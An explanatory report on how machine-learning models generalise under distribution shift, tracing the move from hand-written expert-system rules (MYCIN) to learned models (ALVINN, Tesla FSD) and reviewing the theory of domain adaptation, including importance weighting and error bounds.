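# Generalisation under distribution shift: training data and inductive bias in place of rules for anticipated conditions

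## What does it mean for test conditions to differ from training conditions?

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a company may train a model on one hospital's X-rays and sell it to another hospital with different scanners and patients. Similarly, a spam filter trained on last year's mail has to sort this year's. Generalisation is a model's ability to give correct answers for examples outside its training data. Generalisation under distribution shift is harder because those examples also come from changed conditions. Programmers can write rules by hand for the conditions they foresee, but a learned model has no such rules. Its behaviour in new conditions depends on its training data and on the assumptions built into its design and training.

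### Models, test sets and the i.i.d. assumption

A model, in this sense, is a function f that takes an input x (an X-ray, say) and returns a prediction of the answer y (the diagnosis). Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training sets those numbers with the help of a training set, a collection of inputs paired with correct answers. The ordinary method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer picks a loss function l that scores how bad a prediction is, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as it can:

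R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer wants a low loss on fresh examples, but that loss depends on which distribution the examples come from. A distribution describes how often each kind of input x occurs, and how often it occurs with each correct answer y. If p(x, y) is that distribution, the generalisation error (or risk) is the average loss over all possible pairs, each weighted by p(x, y).

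Nobody knows p exactly, so developers estimate the risk. They set some examples aside before training, the test set, and measure the loss there. The training examples would give too flattering a figure, because a model with enough parameters can memorise them; Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares this to a student who learns the answers to old exam papers by heart. On held-out examples the estimate works like an opinion poll. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 right has an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point, and a larger test set shrinks that error further. (The estimate goes bad if developers keep consulting the same test set, as Google's *Peril of Overfitting* warns.)

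All of this depends on the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, p. An ordinary test set more or less meets this assumption because the developer shuffles one collection of examples and splits it in two, but the examples encountered in use may come from a different distribution, q. Examples from p are in-distribution and those from q are out-of-distribution. More test examples from p give a more precise estimate of performance on p, but they don't show how well the model performs on q unless a further assumption links the two distributions.

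Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* recounts how a start-up ran into this problem with a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy men was harder to obtain than blood from patients, so the company used donations from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without any information about the disease. A test set held out from the same samples would also have given a near-perfect score, because its healthy group would also have been students.

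*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measured such gaps on ten datasets from real applications. In one, models trained with ERM to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out slides from those hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new hospital. The gap might arise because the new hospital's slides are harder for any model. For some other datasets, the researchers ruled out this explanation by training a second model on a mixture that included the test conditions and evaluating both models on the same kind of test data. On the task of finding wheat heads in field photographs, the model trained without the test conditions scored 49.6% and the second model scored 63.3%.

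### Four kinds of shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution of inputs and answers:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. In the second line, p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and p(x|y) is the probability of each input given the answer. For example, the share of patients who both cough and have pneumonia equals the share who cough times the fraction of coughers who have pneumonia. It also equals the share who have pneumonia times the fraction of pneumonia patients who cough. In the main kinds of shift, one factor changes between training and testing while the other stays the same.

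**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of the inputs, which statisticians call covariates, from p(x) to q(x) and keeps p(y|x), so that q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk that goes with a given habit. A model with the correct p(y|x) for every habit needs no adjustment, but most models are approximations, and ERM makes them most accurate where training inputs are common. Storkey illustrates this with a straight line fitted to curved data. The line that fits best overall can fit badly where the new inputs fall. The shift is more drastic when a classifier of cats and dogs trains on photographs and then has to label cartoons,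 since none of its training examples looked like a cartoon cat, although a cartoon cat is still labelled a cat.

Under **label shift**, p(y) changes to q(y) while p(x|y) stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. More people have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August.

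In **concept shift**, p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a translation system could be right in one region and wrong in another. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change, so a patient with the same symptoms may get a different diagnosis. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, rate concept shift as harder to handle than covariate or label shift. It is harder partly because the inputs may look exactly as they did before.

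**Subpopulation shift** changes the proportions of groups in the data but not the distribution within each group. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the training distribution as a weighted sum over K groups, Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y), where pᵢ is the distribution of group i, and the new distribution as Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y). Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95% of adults' sentences right and 70% of children's. Its accuracy is 92.5% on a test set where adults supply nine tenths of the sentences, but 72.5% in a school where children supply nine tenths, even though its accuracy within each group is the same.

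The proportion of each group in the test data is usually unknown in advance, so Koh and colleagues score models by their accuracy on the worst group. If the distribution within each group stays the same, average accuracy on any new mix of these groups can't fall below that score. Their classifier of toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% on the worst group.

### A screening test in two populations

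Label shift can do a lot of damage even when the model doesn't change, as simple arithmetic for a medical screening test shows. Suppose the test correctly identifies 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and 90% of healthy people (its specificity). A clinic first uses it on a population in which 10% are ill, and later on one in which 2% are.

| Per 1,000 people tested | 10% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
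| Ill people | 100 | 20 |
| Ill people who test positive | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 90 | 98 |
| All positive results | 180 | 116 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 50% | 15.5% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 90% | 90% |

A positive result means an even chance of illness in the first population but less than one chance in six in the second, where the few ill people produce only 18 true positives and the many healthy people produce 98 false ones. The probability of illness after a positive result is 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)), where π is the share of people who are ill and the only quantity that differs between the two populations.

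Lipton and colleagues prove in general that under label shift, the distribution of any fixed model's outputs given the true answer stays the same. In this example, the illness can affect the output only through the input, and the inputs that go with illness haven't changed. Sensitivity and specificity therefore carry over to the new population, but the probability that someone who tests positive is ill changes. Overall accuracy stays at 90% here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal, so a clinic that tracked accuracy alone would miss this change.

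Laboratories faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration reminded them that antigen tests return more false positives where the disease is rarer. According to RAPS (2020), a society of regulatory professionals, the agency described a hypothetical test with 98% specificity. When 10% of people have the disease, 80% of that test's positive results are correct.

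### Which factor stays fixed?

In the screening example, if x is the test result, p(y|x) for a positive result fell from 50% to 15.5%, so both factors in the first factorisation changed. Whether a shift looks simple depends on choosing the right factorisation, and the direction of cause and effect is usually the guide. Moreno-Torres and colleagues contrast credit-card fraud, where they take the customer's behaviour to determine the class, with diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms. Covariate shift suits fraud and label shift suits diagnosis. Someone who treats an epidemic as covariate shift assumes that the proportion of people with a cough who have pneumonia is unchanged, when it has risen.

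Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call label shift "prior probability shift", found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, including one in which p(y|x) changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for changes in p(y|x), including the arrival of entirely new classes, such as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is shown a fox.

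Real changes also combine different kinds of shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that covers both. In Koh and colleagues' satellite images, a difference in accuracy between world regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years than the training images.

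### Inductive bias

A model's behaviour under shift depends both on how the data changes and on how the model interpolates between its training examples and extrapolates beyond them. Suppose a training set holds three points, with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and answers 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The rule y = x fits all three. So does y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at each of those inputs. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. At x = 10 they give 10 and 730.

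ERM can't choose between the two rules, since both have zero training loss. A held-out test set can't separate them either if 0, 1 and 2 are the only inputs in the training distribution. Multiplying the added term by any number gives a curve that fits equally well, so there are infinitely many such curves. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data equally well. It may be a restriction, such as considering only straight lines, or a preference for small coefficients. In a neural network, it comes from the arrangement of the connections and the training procedure.

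No inductive bias is correct for every problem. If the quantity follows the curve, the learner biased toward straight lines is wrong at x = 3 even though it fits every training point. Under the i.i.d. assumption, more data can gradually correct a poor bias because new examples keep arriving in the regions where the learner is tested, but the bias goes uncorrected in regions the training data never reach.

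### Natural shift and adversaries

The changes described so far came from seasons, policies, new sites and careless sampling. To create an adversarial example, someone searches for a small alteration to an input that makes the model fail. Beery (2024), in the MIT lecture *Out-of-distribution generalization*, treats adversarial examples separately from natural shift and shows an image classifier that gives a correct answer with 91% confidence, then a wrong one with 99% confidence after carefully computed noise is added. For natural shift, the quantity of interest is the average loss over a new distribution q, while for an attack it is the largest loss that any permitted alteration of an input can cause. A model can do well by the first measure and terribly by the second, because the alterations that fool it may almost never arise by chance.

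Some cases fall in between. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter, and Dive into Deep Learning gives the hypothetical example of loan applicants who all start wearing Oxford shoes after a lender's model has linked Oxfords with repayment. In both cases, people respond to the model but don't compute an alteration for each input. From here on, this report covers shift that arises without anyone constructing inputs to defeat the model.

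## How did training data replace hand-written rules for each condition?

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers who wanted a computer to cope with varied conditions usually wrote rules for the ones they could foresee. They built expert systems this way, storing a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field as if-then rules. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

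### MYCIN outside its rules

John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes how MYCIN worked. The program asked the physician about the patient's age and sex, symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria, and the physician answered in single words or standard phrases. Each rule had a pattern and an action, and MYCIN carried out the action if the pattern matched the facts in its database. A simplified rule might read "if the organism is A and the infection is in the blood, recommend antibiotic B". Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases.

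McCarthy nevertheless called expert systems "brittle", meaning they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't detect when a case fell outside it. If a physician told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhoea, the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. McCarthy presumed that a physician would know this and look elsewhere for how to treat the diarrhoea.

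MYCIN was finished before scientists understood Legionnaires' disease, so the bacterium that causes it was missing from the program's vocabulary. When given the bacterium's name, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". That is unhelpful, but at least the physician knows that the program has no answer. The cholera case is more dangerous because MYCIN accepted the input and gave advice that looked like any other.

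To repair either gap, someone has to notice it and then get a specialist to state what the program should do. Donald Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, considered this extraction of knowledge the critical problem for builders of expert systems. Specialists can readily decide a case but often can't state the rules they follow, so Michie reviewed methods for inferring the rules by computer from a specialist's example decisions. Langley and Simon (1995), in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*, counted this automatic building of knowledge bases among the important applications of machine learning.

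### Holland's learned rules

The computer scientist John Holland kept the if-then rules but had the computer find them. In the 1986 book *Induction*, Holland and three co-authors presented "classifier systems", which they said could perform and learn "without the 'brittleness' characteristic of most expert systems" (quoted in Bull and Kovacs, *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*).

A classifier system receives a description of its situation as a string of 0s and 1s. Each rule has a condition written the same way, but it may also contain #, which matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 111 and 101. The system starts with random rules. Rules that match the current situation bid for control, and those with a record of success and a more specific condition bid higher. If the winning rule's action brings a reward, the rule gains strength, and over time it passes some of that strength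 back to the rules that acted before it. At intervals, an algorithm modelled on evolution copies strong rules, swaps parts between them, makes random changes and replaces weak rules with the results.

The # symbol lets the system respond to situations it has never encountered. If it has seen only 111 and then receives 101, a rule with the condition 111 doesn't apply, but a rule with the condition 1#1 does, and it gives the same answer as before. That answer is right only if the middle digit doesn't matter, which the system can't determine from 111 alone.

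According to Forrest and Mitchell (2016), Holland wanted systems that could cope with "perpetual novelty". Strong rules would handle familiar situations, and newer rules would serve as hypotheses for unfamiliar ones. The practical results were modest. According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014), the first implementation, from 1978, learned a maze with seven locations and then learned a larger maze faster than an untrained system did. But Holland's full design was complicated, researchers struggled to make it behave as he intended, and interest waned until Stewart Wilson published a revised version in 1995.

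### ALVINN learns to steer

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a more convincing demonstration. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built this neural network to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. A programmer writing such a system by hand had to decide which features of the road mattered, write detectors for them, and write an algorithm that turned their positions into a steering direction. A new type of road could require the programmer to do all of this again.

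Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that is tiny by current standards. Its input is a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers. Each number feeds into all five units of a hidden layer, and each hidden unit feeds into all 30 output units, which makes 4,950 connections. The output units represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The connection strengths are adjusted by backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how each connection contributed to the error. Unlike a convolutional network, this network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

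The network doesn't learn to switch on one output unit and leave the others off. Its target is a hill of activity centred on the correct direction:

xᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/10)

Here xᵢ is the target for unit i, and dᵢ is that unit's distance, in units, from the correct direction. The target is 1 at the correct direction, 0.90 one unit away, 0.67 two units away and 0.08 five units away. The software steers toward the centre of mass of the hill around the most active unit, so the chosen direction can fall between two units. With these targets, two slightly different views of a road require only slightly different outputs. Pomerleau deliberately built in this inductive bias toward smooth steering because it makes the task easier to learn.

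### Simulated roads

Pomerleau first trained the network on artificial images, because real ones would have had to show roads under many conditions and would all have had to be collected again if the camera's angle changed. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a program that drew roads from nearly 200 parameters, including the width and curvature of the road, the brightness of the road and its surroundings, and the size and direction of shadows. Pomerleau used random settings of these parameters to generate 1,200 images, each paired with the correct steering direction.

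After 40 passes through these images, an early and larger version of the network came within two units of the correct direction on about 90% of new simulated images. It also steered the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather. Training took half an hour, whereas the university's vision and navigation groups had needed many months of programming and tuning to reach similar performance by hand. This comparison leaves out the time spent writing the road generator.

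The generator's parameters were a list of the conditions Pomerleau had foreseen, and the network had trouble with conditions the list didn't cover well. When the simulated roads curved less than the test road, for example, the network did badly on sharp curves. Roads with several lanes would have required a far more complex generator.

### What a good driver's data leave out

Pomerleau then switched to training on real roads while a person drove. The camera image was the input, and the person's current steering direction was the correct answer. This created a new problem, which he had anticipated in 1989. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training data contain no views from the edge and no examples of steering back from it. When the network drives, it will sometimes drift towards the edge, where the camera image is unlike those it was trained on.

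The network causes this covariate shift itself, because its own steering determines which views it receives in use, whereas the human's steering determined which views were in the training data. As with the start-up's blood test, a test set held out from the same data wouldn't reveal the problem.

Pomerleau's answer was to manufacture the missing views, a technique now called data augmentation. In the version that Pomerleau sets out in most detail, training repeats the following cycle:

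1. The software reduces the current camera image to 30 by 32 pixels.
2. It makes 14 altered copies, which show the road as if the van stood further to the left or right, in steps of 0.25 metres. Pixels near the van move more than distant ones, to keep the perspective correct.
3. It corrects the steering direction for each copy to allow for the displacement.
4. The 15 images replace 15 of the 200 in a store of recent examples. Ten of those removed are the ones on which the network's error is lowest, and the other five are chosen at random.
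5. Backpropagation makes one pass over all 200 examples.

The store also addresses the problem that, on a long straight stretch, the network would train only on straight road and "forget" how to handle curves. Removing the examples the network already handles best stops straight road from filling the store, and the random removals gradually clear out examples in which the driver briefly steered wrongly.

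The correction in step 3 rests on a simple model of steering. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* defines the correct direction as the one that brings the van to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. Suppose that point is 10 metres straight ahead, and a copy shows the road as it would look from one metre further right. If the van follows a circular arc, it has to turn left with a radius of (10² + 1²)/(2 × 1), or about 50 metres. For a shift of 0.25 metres, the turn is much gentler, with a radius of about 200 metres. The copies in that paper are also rotated by up to six degrees, which this example leaves out.

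Pomerleau wrote a geometric procedure that produced examples of a driving rule such as "if the van is too far right, steer left", and the network learned from those examples without him writing the rule itself. He had to know in advance that the van would drift, and roughly how far, but the camera captured what the edge of a dirt road looks like from each position, so he didn't have to know that.

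Pomerleau's network needed only about 50 training cycles, which took five minutes with a person driving at about 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, in varied weather and on parts of the road that were not in its training data. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Ernst Dickmanns's hand-coded system in Germany drove much faster, at up to 60 miles per hour on the autobahn, but it relied on features its programmers had chosen, such as painted lines, and was limited to highways.

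The shifted views didn't prepare ALVINN for every situation. On a dirt road with indistinct edges and a clear ditch on the right, it learned to drive in one direction without trouble but swerved from side to side on the way back. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that the network had only weak detectors for the road itself and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The ditch was a shortcut, a cue that predicted the correct steering in training but not on the return drive. Shifting the images had moved the ditch slightly to either side but never to the other side of the road. Pomerleau concluded that a network needs to see a wide enough variety of situations in training to reduce its reliance on such features.

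### Tesla's version 12

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, live-streamed a drive with version 12 of the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, quotes him as saying that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++, a programming language, and that there was "basically none of that in version 12". The new version had no code written specifically for slowing down at speed bumps, giving cyclists room or recognising roundabouts. Tesla had instead trained it on video from its customers' cars to imitate human drivers. These claims are Tesla's own and apply only to the code that decides how to drive, since a neural network still needs ordinary software to run it.

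Tesla ran into a gap in its data much like Pomerleau's. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of its Autopilot software team, said on the same drive that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. At that rate, 1,000 recorded approaches would contain about five proper stops, and a system trained to imitate the average driver would learn to roll through. Musk said regulators had insisted on proper stops, so Tesla trained the system specially to make them. A programmer could have written that behaviour as a single rule. The special training didn't fully work, since at one intersection the car slowed but crossed the painted line without stopping. At another it almost jumped a red light before Musk intervened.

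Networks replaced the written rules in stages. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving* that Tesla kept hand-written commands for highway driving until the end of September 2024, months after a network had replaced them in cities. Pomerleau had combined networks and rules differently around 1990. He trained one network to follow the road and another to avoid obstacles, and wrote a rule to choose between them. The road-following network steered unless the obstacle network output a sharp turn.

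In figures that drivers submitted to a tracking website, the distance between critical interventions rose from 85 to 724 miles on highways between versions 12.5 and 13.2, but only from 21 to 40 miles in cities, where a network was already driving. Hetzner notes that the highway improvement is much smaller if the count starts after the highway change, which suggests that part of the gain came with that change. This is weak evidence, because volunteers supplied the data and version 13.2 ran only on cars with newer computers.

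### Where the anticipation went

Developers of learned systems still have to anticipate conditions, but they do so by choosing the training data, the objective and the tests. They decide which roads to record, and they alter the recordings to add what is missing. The objective is the quantity that training minimises. ALVINN's objective was to match the driver's steering, and rolling stops score well on an objective of that kind if most drivers make them. In testing, a score of 90% on simulated roads was little guide to performance on real curves that were sharper than the simulated ones, and the problem with the ditch became apparent only when the van drove back the other way.

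| | Hand-written rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer supplies | Conditions and a response to each | Examples, alterations to them, an objective and tests |
| How a new condition gets in | A specialist states a rule and a programmer writes it | The developer finds or makes examples and trains again |
| What happens in an unforeseen case | An error message, or an answer from a rule that doesn't suit the case | An answer of the usual form, which may be right or wrong |
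| How to find out what the system relies on | Read the rules | Test the model or analyse its internal units |

Learning removed some of the designer's work. ALVINN handled stretches of road that were not in its training data, and it learned to detect painted lines on highways and road edges on single-lane tracks without Pomerleau telling it to look for either. He had to foresee kinds of variation, such as sideways drift, but the network dealt with the individual cases. It failed when a whole kind of variation, such as sharp curves or a ditch on the left, was missing from the training data.

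AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report on the state of AI, compares the choice between engineering a solution in advance and learning it from data to nature versus nurture. It quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that use computation win "by a large margin". Driving seems to fit that pattern. Sutton's conclusion is about which methods perform best, so a developer who accepts it still has to decide what the training data should contain.

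Training data made it easier to handle cases that nobody can enumerate. Weather forecasters have equations for the physics of the atmosphere, but no such equations exist for the appearance of a dirt road. ALVINN learned a usable substitute from five minutes of driving, and it learned a new one for a different road from another five minutes.

When training data replaced hand-written rules, engineers lost a readable statement of where the system applies. Kenneth Forbus describes learned models as brittle too, since inputs from outside the training set can sometimes produce arbitrarily wrong results. Most of his examples are images designed to fool a model, so ALVINN's trouble with the ditch is better evidence for ordinary changes in conditions. Hand-written rules were never a complete statement of a system's limits, and a reader needed medical knowledge to see that MYCIN's rules left out half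 the treatment for cholera. But a physician could at least check MYCIN's list of bacteria for the one that causes Legionnaires' disease. None of ALVINN's 4,950 connections was labelled "ditch", and Pomerleau found out what they had encoded only after the van had started to swerve.

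## When can a learner be right about data unlike its training data?

ALVINN's training examples were compatible with many ways of steering in new conditions, so the examples alone couldn't guarantee that it would learn a good one. David Wolpert made the general point precise in 1996 with a no-free-lunch theorem.

### No free lunch

Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a correct answer of 0 or 1, and a training set gives the answers for five of them. There are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the other three answers, and all eight fit the training data. Whatever a learner predicts for the three new inputs, one of the eight ways makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. Averaged over all eight, the learner gets 1.5 out of 3 right, the same as tossing a coin. A learner that predicts the more common answer in the training data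 does no better on average than one that predicts the less common answer.

Wolpert proved that all learners have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set when that error is averaged over every possible rule linking inputs to answers, with equal weight on each rule. This holds even without distribution shift.

The no-free-lunch theorem depends on weighting all possible rules equally. Nearly all of those rules are patternless, so two photographs of a cat that differ in a single pixel are as likely to have different answers as the same one. The theorem implies that a learner needs an inductive bias to do better than chance on new inputs, and that a bias that helps on some problems must hurt on others. It doesn't imply that learning fails on real problems, which are nothing like these patternless rules.

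Under the i.i.d. assumption, a developer can check whether a learner's inductive bias suits the problem, because the learner will score poorly on a held-out test set if the bias is unsuitable. After a shift from p to q, a test set drawn from p no longer provides this check, so much depends on what the developer can assume about how p and q are related.

### Weighting the training examples

The simplest case combines covariate shift, so that p(y|x) stays the same, with overlap, which means that every input that can occur in use could also have occurred in training. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed training under covariate shift in 2000. The average loss in use is

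Σ q(x) p(y|x) l(f(x), y)

where the sum runs over all pairs of input and answer. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

Σ p(x) p(y|x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · l(f(x), y)

The expected error on a new distribution q is an average over the training distribution p, with each loss multiplied by the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A developer who knows the weights can therefore estimate the error on q using only labelled examples from p. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

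Suppose an image classifier trains mostly on daytime images and then works mostly at night:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training images | 80% | 20% |
| Share of images in use | 20% | 80% |
| Weight | 0.25 | 4 |
| Classifier's error | 5% | 25% |

Its error on the training distribution is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. Its error in use is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%. The weighted training average, 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 25% = 21%, matches the error in use provided that night images in use resemble those in training.

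Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few examples determine most of it. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. For 100 training images, 80 with weight 0.25 and 20 with weight 4, it is 100²/325, or about 31. If only one image in 100 showed a night scene, its weight would be 80 and the effective sample size would be less than two. With no night images, calculating the weight for night would require dividing by zero, so the method can't produce an estimate. Worse, software that rescales the weights to average 1 would then return the daytime error of 5% without any warning.

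Training can use the same weights, so that ERM minimises the weighted average loss. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) state in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that standard methods such as maximum likelihood are no longer consistent under covariate shift, meaning that they may not approach the best available model even with unlimited data. The weighted versions are consistent. In Storkey's example of a straight line fitted to curved data, the weights pull the line toward the part of the curve where the new inputs fall. In practice the developer also has to estimate the weights, which is easy for two groups such as day and night but much harder for individual images.

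### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped the assumption that p(y|x) stays the same. They proved an upper limit on the error in use for any model h from a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers:

err_q(h) ≤ err_p(h) + ½ d(p, q) + λ

The source error, err_p(h), is the ordinary error on the training distribution, which a held-out test set can measure.

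The distance d(p, q) is based on how often models in the class disagree with each other. Any two models have a disagreement rate on inputs from p and a disagreement rate on inputs from q. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of models in the class. Differences between p and q that don't change any pair's disagreement rate don't affect the distance. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs because it doesn't depend on correct answers, but using an estimate adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the samples grow.

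The best joint error, λ, is the smallest value of err_p + err_q that any single model in the class achieves. It is small if one model would do well on both distributions.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. On q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so err_q(h) is at most err_q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on q. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on p by at most ½ d(p, q). They can disagree on p only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on p is at most err_p(h) + err_p(h*). The two errors of h* sum to λ, so combining these inequalities gives the bound. If the error of h on p is 9%, ½ d(p, q) is 10% and λ is 4%, its error on q is at most 23%.

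Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, using classifiers that judged whether a review was positive or negative. They trained the classifiers on reviews of other types of product, such as books or kitchenware, and tested them on clothing reviews. To approximate the distance, they trained a linear classifier to tell the training reviews from the clothing reviews. The easier these were to tell apart, the higher the error on clothing reviews, as the theory predicts. But the bound's numerical value was useless, because for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, the error expected from random guessing.

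The more serious problem is λ, because it includes an unidentified model's error on q. Estimating λ requires labelled examples from q, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, a developer with enough of those wouldn't need to adapt a model from elsewhere. For the reviews, they assumed λ was negligible, reasoning that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. That is a reasonable judgement about English, but nobody can confirm it from the unlabelled reviews.

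*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightened this kind of bound by changing the goal of training. The new goal is a model h that disagrees with each model f in the class on the test inputs no more often than f is wrong on the training data. In particular, h disagrees with the best joint model h* on q at most err_p(h*) of the time. Adding h*'s own error on q, err_q(h*), bounds the test error of h by λ. This removes the separate source error from the bound but leaves λ. If training achieves the goal only on the training inputs, a distance term also remains.

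### Why the unknown terms can't be dropped

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that covariate shift plus a small distance doesn't guarantee success for any algorithm that has no labelled examples from q, however well it uses the unlabelled inputs. Covariate shift plus a small λ doesn't guarantee success for such an algorithm either.

In their counterexample for a small distance, training and test inputs alternate along a line like odd and even house numbers. The answer is 0 for every training input and 1 for every test input. The models in the class are thresholds, which answer 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right. Any stretch of the line holds almost the same share of the training inputs as of the test inputs, so the distance is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no input has two different answers. Yet a learner that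 fits the training data predicts 0 everywhere and gets nearly every test input wrong. A threshold that is right about the test inputs is wrong about the training inputs next to them, so λ is close to 1.

The other combination fails for a simpler reason. Suppose all the training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5 and have the answer 1, while the test inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. The correct threshold could be anywhere from 0.5 upward. Wherever it is, it makes no errors on the training or test data, so λ is zero. But every threshold from 0.5 upward fits the training data perfectly, so the learner can't tell which one is correct.

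These examples show that covariate shift alone guarantees little. It constrains the answers only for inputs that occur in both the training and test data, and in a large space of possible inputs, such as photographs, the same input hardly ever appears twice. Ben-David and colleagues also found pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data in which weighting the examples greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the total number of examples required grows without limit as the space of inputs grows, even under strong assumptions. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from q, which are often easy to collect.

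### Assumptions that can take the place of overlap

Ben-David, Luu and their co-authors wanted assumptions that were mathematically precise, that an expert in the field could judge, and that were strong enough to support a guarantee. They thought very few of the assumptions then in use met all three conditions. Some candidate assumptions come from knowledge of how the data arise.

A learner can be right about unfamiliar data if the underlying causal mechanism is stable. Suppose the correct steering direction depends only on where the road's edges are. Then the training data and the new data need to overlap only in the position of the edges, and a new ditch on the left doesn't change the answer. ALVINN's training data would have been sufficient for a learner restricted to the edges. The assumption lets a learner treat an unfamiliar combination as a set of familiar parts, but someone has to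 know which parts matter. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method that uses several training environments to try to identify them. Even a stable mechanism doesn't determine the answer if the road bends more sharply than any road in training.

For inputs beyond the training range, the developer has to know something about the form of the function. In lecture notes, Tian (2024) presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues for the case in which the model family contains the true p(y|x) and the training data are informative enough to determine its parameters. Ordinary maximum likelihood then adapts to covariate shift without any weights. With n training examples, its excess loss on the new distribution is at most of the order of

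Tr(I_q I_p⁻¹) / n

where the matrices I_p and I_q, called Fisher information, measure how strongly data from each distribution depend on the parameters.

Suppose a learner estimates the slope of a line through the origin from noisy answers at inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. An error in the slope causes a squared prediction error proportional to x², which averages 1/3 over the training inputs and is 100 at x = 10. A prediction at x = 10 therefore needs 300 times as many examples to be as accurate as the average prediction within the training range, but none of those examples has to be near 10. If the true relation bends after x = 1, this calculation no longer applies.

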